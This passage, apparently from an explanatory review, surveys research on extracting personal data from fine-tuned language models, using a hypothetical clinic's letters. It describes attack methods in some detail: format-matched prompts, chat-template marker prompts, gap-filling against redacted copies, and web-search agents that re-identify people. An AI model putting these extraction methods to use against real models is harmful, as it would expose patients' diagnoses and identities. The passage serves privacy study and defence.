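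The large jump between the tiers may therefore occur because the appointment details identify the patient better than a name and a list of medications do, or because the model continues a note more faithfully when the prompt resembles a note.

Prompts about patients outside the training data had the same layout, and the model's answers about them were close to chance, so the layout alone did not reveal diagnoses. But the appointment details alone might not have revealed them either. Testing this would require a prompt that gives the same details in an ordinary sentence, and none of the six tiers included one.

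Who counts as a threat depends partly on how much prior knowledge helps an attacker. Someone who finds an appointment reminder has the patient's details but may never have seen one of the practice's notes, whereas a billing clerk may have seen hundreds.

### Invented people and six levels of knowledge

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, included a level of prior knowledge at which the attacker knows only the target's name and how the training text is written. They turned each medical or legal question they took from Reddit into a longer conversation in which a chatbot helped an invented person with tasks such as finding a clinic or writing to a lawyer. The names, cities, email addresses and dates of birth were synthetic, so the base model could not have learned them earlier. Each person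 appeared in two or three conversations on average.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations. Their attacker always knew the target's name and could see the model's token probabilities. They counted an attempt as successful if the correct detail was among the attacker's top 50 guesses, so a success doesn't mean the attacker knew which guess was correct. The table shows the results for cities in the medical conversations.

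| What the attacker knows besides the name | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% | 4.7 |
| Background, such as age, gender and race | 12.4% | 20.9% | 8.5 |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% | 7.6 |
| A short summary of the symptoms | 12.1% | 20.0% | 7.9 |
| The subject area and format of the conversations | 7.6% | 22.3% | 14.7 |
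| The target's record with personal details removed | 8.0% | 22.6% | 14.6 |

To simulate an attacker who knows only the subject area and format of the training conversations, the researchers wrote prompts in the same style but with generic content, such as a headache. These prompts worked as well as the target's own redacted record, so on this measure an attacker would gain almost nothing more from knowing what the target had told the chatbot.

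The difference is even clearer for e-mail addresses in the legal conversations. The attacker recovered 20.3% of them when given the format of the records, 14.9% with only the name and 13.6% with the redacted record. If the target were a dataset instead of a model, an attacker with the person's redacted record could hardly do worse than one who knew only the format.

However, some of the gain over the base model may come from general patterns, such as which cities are common in the conversations and how the e-mail addresses are usually formed. A prompt in the right format may elicit these patterns, and with 50 guesses there are many chances for them to yield a correct answer. The researchers could separate this effect from what the model learned about individuals by also testing invented people left out of the training, much as Ronaghi and colleagues used patients outside the training data.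 Without that comparison, the 14.7 points are an upper estimate of what the format reveals about the individuals themselves.

Dates of birth are much harder to guess, and the format was almost useless for finding them. In the medical conversations, the attacker found 0.2% of them with the format and 2.6% with the redacted record. Knowing the target's age and other background gave 1.5%, which is worse than guessing at random from age alone. A person's age leaves about 365 possible dates of birth, so someone who picked 50 of them at random would be right about 14% of the time.

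Some correct information made the attack less successful. Furukawa and Oprea added eight examples of real people and their actual cities to prompts that otherwise contained only the target's name. This reduced the success rate for cities from 15.7% to 5.0% in the medical conversations but raised it from 36% to 42% in the legal conversations, so the effect is hard to predict. Somebody searching a file could ignore facts about other people, but a model's answer depends on everything in the prompt.

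The attack also worked on a commercial model whose parameters the attacker could not see. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical conversations through the company's interface, which returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Knowing only the name, the attacker found 8.1% of cities and 13.2% of e-mail addresses, compared with 2.9% and 5.5% for the base model. These rates are lower than for Qwen, but the attacker had to use a simplified method.

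The same knowledge can be more useful against a larger model. With a summary of the symptoms and five guesses, there was no gain for e-mail addresses against the version with three billion parameters, a gain of 4.8 percentage points against the one with seven billion, and a gain of 13.8 points against the one with 14 billion.

A clinic can redact the details attackers are looking for, even though it cannot control what they already know. Furukawa and Oprea measured how this redaction affects a model's usefulness. They used Presidio, an open-source tool, to replace personal details with labels such as "person", then fine-tuned the model on the redacted text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 2.37 to 2.47 in the medical conversations and from 2.25 to 2.37 in the legal ones.

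Redaction did more harm on tasks that require personal details, such as editing a letter that the user has supplied. The model had learned to write the redaction labels, so it sometimes put them where the user's own details belonged. Its answers were free of labels in only 64.3% of the medical tasks and 84.8% of the legal ones, compared with 100% for the model without redaction. The clinic's doctors would notice immediately if their draft letters had "person" in place of the patient's name. Realistic surrogates might avoid the problem, but Furukawa and Oprea did not test them.

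### What lists of quasi-identifiers leave out

Other experiments suggest that an attacker can gain a good deal from knowing what the training text looks like. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested models whose original training data included Enron e-mails. They prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, 5,000 times in each of three ways and counted how many different e-mail addresses and phone numbers from the Enron messages it produced.

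| Prompt | Real e-mail addresses | Real phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A blank e-mail header, with every field empty | 374 | 76 |
| Sentences that lead up to an address or number | 114 | 59 |
| The first twelve words of real training e-mails | 413 | 180 |

A blank e-mail header contains no information about anybody, but prompting the model with one produced almost as many e-mail addresses as prompting it with real text from the training data. The header also produced far more addresses than sentences written to elicit them, probably because it looks like the start of an Enron e-mail. The model may have guessed some of the addresses, since many companies form them from employees' names. Phone numbers are harder to guess, and for these the real text worked more than twice as well as the header.

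This fits Furukawa and Oprea's results for cities and dates of birth. The format can be enough to extract details that follow a pattern, but arbitrary details seem to require some of the text that surrounded them in training. The neighbour's target, a diagnosis, is somewhere in between, because common illnesses are easy to guess and rare ones like the beekeeper's are not.

Developers train chat models on conversations formatted with markers that show where each turn begins. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt consisting only of these markers can make a model produce text that resembles examples from later in its training. Anyone who can download such a model can usually look up the markers.

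Knowing the subject of the training data can also help an attacker. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares prompts that name a topic with prompts that supply likely opening words. In one test on a seven-billion-parameter model, the topic prompts recovered 1.19% of the training examples almost word for word. The opening-word prompts recovered 0.37%, even though the attacker using them had also tampered with the training data to make the model leak more. The topic does not have to appear in the training text, so the attacker needs only a general idea of what the text is about.

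None of this knowledge would appear on a list of quasi-identifiers, which contains only facts that vary from person to person. The layout of a letter is the same for every patient, so it cannot distinguish one from another, and an agency releasing a data file has no reason to keep it secret. But knowing the layout can make personal facts more useful to someone attacking a model. An attack scenario for a model should therefore state what the attacker knows about the training text as well as about the target.

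The clinic's letters follow a standard layout, and each of its 10,000 patients may have a copy of one at home. If the beekeeper's neighbour has been a patient there, they know how a letter begins, which headings follow and roughly where the diagnosis comes. The neighbour may also know the beekeeper's age, his doctor's name and the week he was in hospital. Masking the beekeeper's name would leave the layout and these other details in his letter, so the neighbour could still write a prompt that matches them.

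## Rare records and repeated text

The beekeeper's letter would be the riskiest in the clinic's collection if the letters were records in a data file, because his description fits nobody else. But a model may be more likely to reveal a different letter, because text that appears in many letters has more chances to affect the model during training than text that appears in one. If the clinic chose which letters to protect by uniqueness alone, it could overlook the patients whose letters the model repeats most readily.

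### Copies and extraction

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable if a model completes it word for word when given the text that preceded it in the training data. They tested GPT-Neo models on passages that appeared between 2 and about 900 times in the Pile. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of extractable passages by about the same number of percentage points. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies. To see how often a model could guess the continuation, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. It completed 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

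Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, had models generate text freely and counted how often training passages appeared in the output. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the rate grows as the cube of the number of copies, as it seems to here, a passage with eight copies would appear about 500 times as often as a passage with one. A model trained on data without exact duplicates produced about one-twentieth as much training text.

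The low risk that these studies suggest for a patient whose letter appears once may not hold for the clinic. Both studies used models trained on huge web collections, in which any one passage is a tiny part of the data. The clinic has only 10,000 letters, and fine-tuning often makes several passes through them. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a model reproduced training text, whether the text appeared in the data once or many times.

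### What a single record adds

An extraction rate does not show how much a particular record contributed. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured this by comparing models trained with and without a document x:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in the document that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not.

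The highest scores went to unusual text, such as a passage in capital letters (0.65). A news report about a specific event scored 0.28, and a stock-market notice that followed a common template scored 0.04. Among documents with near-copies, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39), the reverse of the pattern for extraction.

The reversal occurs because a model counted as "trained without" a repeated document may still have trained on another copy of it. Suppose a document has eight copies and a model trains on a random quarter of the data. When one copy is absent, the chance that the other seven are absent too is 0.75⁷, or 13%. In the other 87% of cases, the training data includes at least one of them.

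Unusual text does not always score highly. Zhang and colleagues found that the most difficult documents, many of them badly formatted, had low scores because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a good learner might need to memorize rare cases. Suppose it has to name a disease from a description of the patient, and the population has a few common types of patient and many rare ones. Some types will appear only once in the training data. If the other examples don't help identify the right answer for such a type, the learner can get it right only by memorizing that one example.

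This is worthwhile if the type makes up about one in n of the population, because another such patient will probably come along. If the type is far rarer, it helps almost nobody. A single example does not show which of these is true, so a learner that wants the benefit has to memorize both. Feldman proves that

extra error ≥ τ × expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong

where τ works out as the expected frequency of a type, given that it appeared exactly once. In a numerical example with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are one-offs, and a learner that fails to fit them makes roughly 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner.

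Statistical agencies face the same uncertainty when they find a sample unique and cannot tell whether it is also a population unique. They want to protect the record in case it is, whereas Feldman's learner memorizes such a record in case the population contains others like it.

Feldman's proof concerns labels in classification, and a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. The clinic's doctors also do not need everything in a rare letter. Ordinary fine-tuning does not separate a link between unusual symptoms and a rare disease, which could help the next patient, from a link between the disease and a beekeeper's village, which could not.

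### The beekeeper and the teacher

Suppose the clinic's software stored a retired teacher's letter eight times by mistake. She is from the main town, and her description fits 20 residents. The table compares her with the beekeeper, using his invented probabilities from the earlier example and new invented ones for her. The clinic has masked both names.

| | Beekeeper | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who fit the description | 1 | 20 |
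| Uniqueness score (1 divided by that number) | 100% | 5% |
| Copies of the letter | 1 | 8 |
| Chance that the model completes the diagnosis | 34% | 90% |
| The same chance after removing one copy | 0.04% | 88% |
| The same chance after removing every copy | 0.04% | 2% |

The beekeeper's uniqueness score is 100%, which makes him appear 20 times as risky as the teacher. His score would be the same even if the model had learned nothing from his letter, and the teacher's score doesn't reflect her extra copies.

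Extraction rates give the opposite ranking, 90% for the teacher and 34% for the beekeeper, but they don't measure whether an attacker could tell whose diagnosis was extracted. Counterfactual memorization, measured by removing a single copy, puts the beekeeper first again, at 34 points to the teacher's 2. The teacher's score is low because seven copies of her letter remain in the training data. Removing all eight raises it to 88 points.

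A rough estimate of the risk multiplies the chance that the diagnosis appears in the model's output by the chance that the attacker attributes it to the right person. If the attacker does not know who was a patient, this gives 34% for the beekeeper and 4.5% for the teacher (90% × 1/20). If the attacker knows the teacher was a patient, which leaves two candidates, her risk rises to 45%, higher than the beekeeper's. If the clinic had left her name in the letter, her risk could be as high as 90%. Masking names therefore helps the teacher much more than the beekeeper.

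### Near-copies of a rare patient

The clinic can find the teacher's eight identical letters with a simple search. Letters from one patient's eight admissions are harder to match, because doctors often paste the medical history from the previous letter and change a date or a dose. Knolle, Menten, Jungmann and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, note that patients often contribute several similar records and that earlier research mostly measured attacks across whole datasets.

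In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization. They inserted artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them into training data, and tested how well a membership attack could detect the originals. They then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

| Change to each near-copy | Worth of one near-copy, in exact copies |
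|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by another model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Paraphrases keep the meaning but had less effect than near-copies with 15 random words replaced, whose effect was 0.43. Pasted text is a particular problem because shared wording seems to matter much more than shared meaning, at least in the models tested, which had one to three billion parameters.

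The effect also appears in fine-tuning. In the earlier *Mosaic Memory* (2024), the same researchers hid passages in 100 books and fine-tuned a model on them once. The membership attack scored 0.59 for passages with one copy, 0.90 for passages with ten identical copies, and still 0.87 when the ten copies differed by four tokens each.

If the beekeeper had eight letters that repeated the same history, each with a tenth of the tokens changed, the repeated part would have about the effect of five exact copies (1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2). His record would then be repeated, like the teacher's, as well as unique.

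The usual checks could easily miss him. A program that counts letters instead of patients would find eight with the same quasi-identifiers and treat him as one of eight patients. A common clean-up method deletes exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, so it would miss any passage in which a date or dose changes more often than every 50 tokens. Removing one of his letters and retraining would show little difference, because similar text would remain in the others. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues for the same reason that a passage with a near-copy in the training data is not a valid example of unseen text. The clinic would have to remove all his letters together for this test, and treat them as one unit under differential privacy.

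### Names the model never had to write

The clinic's model learned to write whole letters, but hospitals also fine-tune models for narrower tasks in which the input contains names and the desired output does not. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* examines whether models retain those names anyway. In one test, Szep and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries. They then gave it the 50 tokens before a name and let it continue.

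The model completed one name correctly, no more than the base model. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of each name, the model made 91 correct completions and the base model made 25, though both figures covered only 15 different names. This is a small leak for an attacker who already has the surrounding text.

How often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it (R² = 0.237). Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only at a learning rate ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. This is compatible with the results on copied passages, because a surname can appear in 50 different sentences without any sentence being repeated.

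They compared four defences: differential privacy, unlearning, regularization and preference optimization. Unlearning lowers the probability of chosen names after fine-tuning, and regularization does much the same during fine-tuning. Preference optimization trains the finished model to favour a passage with masked names over the original. The table shows single runs on the discharge summaries. The task score measures how closely the model's plans match the real ones.

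| Defence | Task score | Correct names, given the first letter | Matches with any name in the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 0.52 | 25 | 9,638 |
| None | 0.71 | 91 | 11,754 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 6) | 0.70 | 30 | 5,624 |
| Unlearning | 0.67 | 31 | 9,456 |
| Regularization | 0.68 | 6,841 | 17,102 |
| Preference optimization | 0.71 | 31 | 6,298 |

The last column is a poor measure of leakage. The base model had not been trained on the summaries and still produced thousands of matches, presumably because many patients have common names. The column before it is more informative, and it shows that regularization made leakage much worse. Over repeated runs, the other three defences averaged 27 to 31 correct names, compared with 46 without protection.

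The ranking changed with an eight-billion-parameter model. Preference optimization reduced the correct names from 48 to 3, while differential privacy left 50. But unlearning, regularization and preference optimization all need someone to identify the names first, as redaction does.

### When fine-tuning memorizes rare details

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, looked for a measure that does not need a list of sensitive words. They split the training records into halves and train one model on each. For every token in a record, they then calculate

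advantage = log(probability under the model that saw the record) − log(probability under the other model)

Patterns that appear in both halves raise both probabilities, so their effects largely cancel out. The remaining advantage comes mostly from the individual record. If the name of the beekeeper's disease had a probability of 0.34 under one model and 0.0004 under the other, its three tokens would have an average advantage of about 2.2.

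The method requires all of a person's information to be in the same half. If the clinic split its files at random, the chance that all eight copies of the teacher's letter were in the same half would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. If copies were in both halves, both models would learn her diagnosis and the advantage could almost disappear.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases, then measured how much the models memorized the personal details in them. Memorization increased with smaller training sets, higher learning rates, and training beyond the point where predictions on new text stopped improving. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at that point.

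Stopping there is standard practice, but it protected rare details least. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples required the model to give an applicant's favourite number, which it could only memorize. When the researchers trained on those 20 alone, the best stopping point came after one pass, because there was nothing general to learn. The model memorized the 20 numbers far more strongly when they were mixed in with the other examples. It was still improving on the ordinary examples, so training continued for several more passes, each repeating the 20 numbers.

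The clinic would have the same problem with the beekeeper, because it would stop training when the model's predictions for new letters were best on average, and one unusual letter barely affects that average.

Averages can also hide risk in attack results. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite Knolle and colleagues' audit of medical imaging models, in which the attack barely beat chance overall but could determine almost perfectly whether some patients' data was in the training set. According to Nature Asia, the more vulnerable groups included people with rare diseases and racial minorities.

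Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a defence, also called TRAP, that penalizes a model during training whenever a token's advantage exceeds a threshold. In the favourite-number experiment, an unprotected model memorized the 20 numbers almost perfectly. TRAP reduced memorization to close to the level of an untrained model with almost no loss of predictive accuracy, while differential privacy strong enough to approach that level made predictions much worse.

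This is promising for patients like the beekeeper because the penalty is largest where a single record has the most influence. But it offers no guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the defence. The protected model also learns directly from only half of the records.

### How other people's records change the risk

Each score so far describes one person or one letter. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) show in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that the risk to one person can change even when the data about that person stay the same. They inserted e-mail addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned ten GPT-2 models on the result, the first with 10% of the addresses, the second with those and another 10%, and so on.

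The model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, compared with 57 for the model trained on half. More importantly, addresses from the first 10% became up to about 7.5 times as likely to appear in the output once the rest were added to the training data. Some of this increase may occur because the model writes more addresses and so produces more real ones by chance, but the people concerned are exposed either way.

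The order of training also matters. The researchers found 177 addresses that the model did not output soon after training on them, but did output after training on later text with similar names. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that later stage of training, the model output only 10 of these addresses.

Removing some people's data can also expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the model again from the start and repeated the same 25,000 prompts. The model produced new addresses, and it took four rounds before it produced none. Models retrained without any deletions produced fewer new addresses, so random variation between training runs does not explain the result. The newly exposed addresses had already been fairly probable under the original model, which suggests that it was close to producing them.

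The experiments covered only e-mail addresses, which share first names and domains, so the effect may be weaker for a diagnosis. But they undermine any score that treats a record's risk as a fixed property of the record. Although a second beekeeper in the village would halve the first one's uniqueness score in a data file, a second letter with similar wording could make the first letter easier to extract from a model. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit on each record's influence holds whatever the other records contain.

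If the teacher asks the clinic to delete her data, and the clinic removes all eight copies and retrains, her risk falls. But the clinic measured the other 9,999 patients' risk on the old model, so it would have to measure their risk again on the new one.

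## Where redaction fails

The clinic can redact at four points. It can mask identifiers in the letters before it trains the model. It can train on the original letters and share only a redacted copy. It can screen the model's answers. Or it can train the finished model further so that it stops giving certain details. Only masking before training keeps a detail out of the model, because in the other three cases the model learns from the full letters.

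### Identifiers that nobody marked

Masking before training protects patients only if the clinic can find what identifies them. Researchers usually measure how well software does this by comparing its output with human annotations. A detail that both the software and the annotators overlook does not count as a miss.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, found identifiers that trained annotators had missed in 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. The annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Language models redacted the same notes and removed 414 items the annotators had not marked. These would normally count as false alarms, but an expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all 49 were identifiers. They included abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital, codes for operating rooms and the names of buildings.

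The 49 items contained 22 different terms. The researchers marked these terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes with the largest discrepancies, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with standard instructions had missed 2.8% of the identifiers in these notes according to the old annotations, and 15.3% according to the new ones.

The ten notes were the worst cases, so 15.3% is not a typical rate. An attacker would also learn little from many of the added identifiers. Anyone who queries the clinic's model already knows which clinic trained it, so the clinic's own abbreviation reveals nothing new. The name of another hospital that treated the patient would reveal more.

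The clinic can reduce these misses by listing local types of identifier in the software's instructions. When Palacios and colleagues added four such categories, including pager numbers and building names, the model found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed before. It also deleted more harmless text, so precision fell from 88% to 81%. They based the categories on errors in the same notes, so another hospital would need its own list and might get worse results.

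A longer list would not help much with the remark about the beekeeper's hives. Even if the staff thought to add "hives", the software could not simply delete the word, because letters about allergies often use it to mean a rash.

### What the remaining text reveals

Even if the software finds every identifier on the list, the remaining text still describes a particular person. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much that text reveals, using 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They removed the Safe Harbor identifiers with a standard tool, then trained BERT to predict six facts from a redacted note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer than the median, and the year and month of the note.

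The predictions beat guessing for all six attributes and were right about sex more than 99.7% of the time. Safe Harbor lets hospitals keep a patient's sex in the record, so that result is not a failure of redaction. The borough results are more worrying because Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove places smaller than a state.

| What the model could read | AUROC for predicting the borough |
|---|---|
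| The diagnosis only | 0.586 |
| The redacted note | 0.784 |
| The original note | 0.828 |

Redaction removed only a small part of what a note revealed about where the patient lived. Some of the 0.784 may come from identifiers that the tool missed, and this experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the surviving context. The result for the diagnosis alone does not have this problem, and it shows that an illness by itself gives a little information about a patient's address, because health varies between neighbourhoods.

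Jiang and colleagues then simulated an attacker who looks up the predicted facts in a patient database and picks a match at random. At best, this attacker found the right person for 0.34% of notes. An attacker who instead guessed the most common value of each fact found the right person for at most 0.0091% of notes, so using the redacted text made the attack about 37 times as successful.

The researchers gave their attacker two large advantages: a collection of notes labelled with the correct facts, and a database of every patient. But the six facts the attacker tried to predict were very coarse. They allow 5,760 combinations, and if patients were spread evenly, each combination would match about 30 of them, so even perfect predictions would usually leave many candidates. A real attacker could use other details in the note to choose among them.

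Jiang and colleagues calculate that accepting a risk of 0.34% would expose more than 800,000 of the 278 million people in American cities. This estimate holds only if attackers can always narrow their search to a group about as small as one hospital's patients. In a database 100 times as large, roughly 100 times as many people would fit the same six facts.

### The neighbour supplies the name

The beekeeper's neighbour already knows who he is, so they don't need a database or a prediction to identify him. They can learn his diagnosis from the model even though the clinic masked his name.

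How much the neighbour learns depends on how many people the model's answer could be about. Suppose the region has 20 beekeepers, two of whom were patients, and only one letter links a beekeeper to this disease. The table assumes the model has memorized whatever link remains in that letter.

| What the clinic masks in his letter | Whom the answer could be about | Chance that it is about him | The same chance if the neighbour knows he was a patient |
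|---|---|---|---|
| His name | Him alone | 100% | 100% |
| His name and village | Any of 20 beekeepers | 5% | 50% |
| His name, village and occupation, but not the remark about his hives | Any of 20 beekeepers | 5% | 50% |

Masking his name protects him from a stranger, who learns only that some beekeeper is ill. Masking the village as well protects him from a neighbour who does not know he was in hospital. Masking the word "beekeeper" adds no protection in this example, because the remark about his hives still reveals his trade. The clinic would have to remove that remark too to stop the model from learning a link between beekeeping and the disease.

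People have combined outside knowledge with nameless records in this way before. Palacios and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 research on hospital discharge records from Washington State. The records listed the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician, but no names or addresses. Using news reports about 81 named patients, Sweeney matched 35 of them to a single record each.

### Attackers who can search the web

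People used to match records to news reports by hand. Language models with web search can now do it automatically, so a stranger can learn some of what a neighbour knows. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well language models identify people from anonymized text. They generated 822 interviews about work, each based on a real person who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to a page about themselves. After removing all personal names, they asked 15 model configurations, most with web search, to identify the speaker.

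The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Blocking web search would therefore not stop the attack.

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews whose speakers had already been identified by at least one of 12 configurations. They used Presidio to mask the remaining named entities, such as places and organisations. At least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews, and the average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. Presidio changed just 0.42% of the characters. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job together with a project and the time it took.

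Wen and Li measured the 85.3% on interviews that an agent had already solved without masking, so the same figure before masking was 100%. The speakers were also unusually easy to find, because all of them had put information about themselves online. The result therefore does not show that search agents can identify most people from masked text. In a separate test on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymized form, Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 people, or 3.4%. They did not know the true identities, so some correct matches may be missing from that count.

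AgentDoxx also tests released text, whereas an attacker who has only the clinic's model must first extract a comparable passage from it. Whether the attacker can then identify the patient depends partly on the patient's online presence. A beekeeper who sells honey through a website would be easier to find than a retired teacher who is never online.

Rewriting works much better than masking against these agents. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) built a system called AURA. A language model with web search first works out which details in a text could identify someone. AURA then replaces those details with vaguer ones, produces several versions and selects one that reveals little while keeping as much useful content as possible. They tested it on 53 of the real interviews, each of which an agent had matched to a specific person or a small group,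 such as a paper's co-authors. The table gives the range over three attacking models. The last column shows how much a reader could still recover about the speakers' backgrounds and what they said.

| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| An earlier rewriting system based on a language model | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each text | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
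| Rewriting with differential privacy (ε = 10 for each token) | 0 | 0% |

AURA could change "keeps hives behind the church" in the beekeeper's letter to "works outdoors" with little loss to the doctors, who rarely need to know his trade. But it offers no mathematical guarantee, and a better search agent might identify people whom these three could not. Li, Wen and Li also tested it on interviews about work, where vagueness does less harm than it might in a description of symptoms.

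### Models trained on redacted records

A model may reveal much less than the redacted records it was trained on. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records. Its developers had trained it on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The researchers took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data and 10,000 from outside it, and tried to tell the two sets apart by how well the model predicted each pair.

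The attacks barely beat guessing, which would score 0.5. The simplest scored 0.539, and the others ranged from 0.513 to 0.549. Rephrasing the questions and answers made no difference (0.540), so an attacker would not need the exact wording, but the attack revealed very little either way.

The simplest attack correctly flagged 1.46% of the pairs in the training data when set to wrongly flag 1% of those outside it. If an attack on the clinic's model worked equally well on residents, of whom one in ten was a patient, about 14% of the people it flagged would be patients, compared with 10% of residents picked at random.

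These results are reassuring about Llemr but are weak evidence about the clinic. Llemr's patient histories consisted of coded events such as laboratory tests and prescriptions, which contain fewer personal remarks than a letter. The attacks also used only one pair at a time, while a real attacker could combine many questions about the same patient. Without a version of Llemr trained on identified records, nobody can tell whether redaction caused the low scores. Redaction does not always make membership attacks fail, since attacks on Lukas and colleagues' redacted court-case model scored 0.82.

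Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, compared different treatments of the training text. They trained BERT and similar models on discharge summaries and legal texts. They found that removing direct identifiers before training did not stop the models from memorizing indirect ones. Their own method keeps the text but never trains the model to predict a name, or any word that appears in only one person's documents. They report that this offers a good balance between privacy and usefulness.

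The rule would catch a nickname that only one patient uses, but it could easily miss the beekeeper. Other letters may mention his village, beekeeping or the disease, so the three words could each pass the test even though no other letter combines them. The method can also check short phrases, but this would miss the combination if the words are paragraphs apart.

A direct test of redaction would compare two matched models that can write letters, one trained on the raw text and the other on a well-redacted version. Attackers who know progressively more about a patient would then try to get the patient's diagnosis from each model. It is not clear that anyone has run this experiment. Lukas and colleagues compared raw and redacted text, but their attackers looked for names. Ronaghi and colleagues varied what the attacker knew, but all their notes still contained names. Boutet and colleagues used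 BERT and similar models, which do not write letters.

Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect that redaction would help a good deal. The prompts that revealed most about diagnoses contained appointment details, and Safe Harbor would remove most of these from the notes. A model trained on the redacted notes could not learn to link the removed details to an illness. But an attacker could still describe a patient by occupation, family and symptoms, and the experiment does not show how well that would work on a model that had learned nothing else about the patient's identity.

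### A redacted copy of letters the model has seen

Suppose the clinic trains its model on the original letters, because names help it write natural text, and gives outside researchers a redacted copy of the same letters. The model makes the redacted copy less safe because it was trained on the masked details, so anyone who has both can try to use the model to fill in the gaps.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R.*, measured how often this works. They fine-tuned open models on three collections of original texts and gave the attacker masked versions of texts from each. The attacker could query the fine-tuned model, see its token probabilities and compare them with those of the base model. The method, Recollect and Rank, collects possible answers for each gap and ranks them by how well the model predicts the text with each one filled in. The table shows how often the first guess was right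 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Training text | Recollect and Rank | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| European court cases | 25.7% | 13.5% |
| Enron e-mails | 33.3% | 19.1% |
| Synthetic texts from a privacy competition | 28.9% | 11.7% |

The new method did better largely because it used the words on both sides of a gap, while two of the older ones used only the words before it. More context also helped, raising the success rate for court cases from 23% for passages of 50 to 100 words to 35% for passages of 150 to 200 words. A redacted copy that preserves more of each letter is therefore more useful to both researchers and attackers.

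It is unclear how much of this success came from fine-tuning. The court cases and the Enron e-mails had been public for years, so Llama may have seen many of them before Meng and colleagues fine-tuned it. They acknowledge the problem but do not report how many gaps the base model could have filled without fine-tuning. This is less of a concern for the synthetic texts, because competition organisers released them only in 2024.

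Some gaps are also easy to fill from general knowledge. Meng and colleagues' attack did better on locations than on people's names, probably because a few large cities appear often. Many of the masked dates in the synthetic texts were just years. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports tests in 32 languages and concludes more broadly that such attacks succeed mainly because the prompt contains clues to the answer, as in the earlier example, where an e-mail to a masked recipient mentions johndoe.com.

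One of Meng and colleagues' comparisons suggests that guessing is not the whole explanation. They ranked the candidates only by how much better the fine-tuned model predicted them than the base model did, which largely cancels out what the base model had already learned. The top-ranked candidate was still correct 19% to 27% of the time. Fine-tuning had apparently made many of the correct answers stand out, though with a short list of candidates, some correct picks would be likely by chance.

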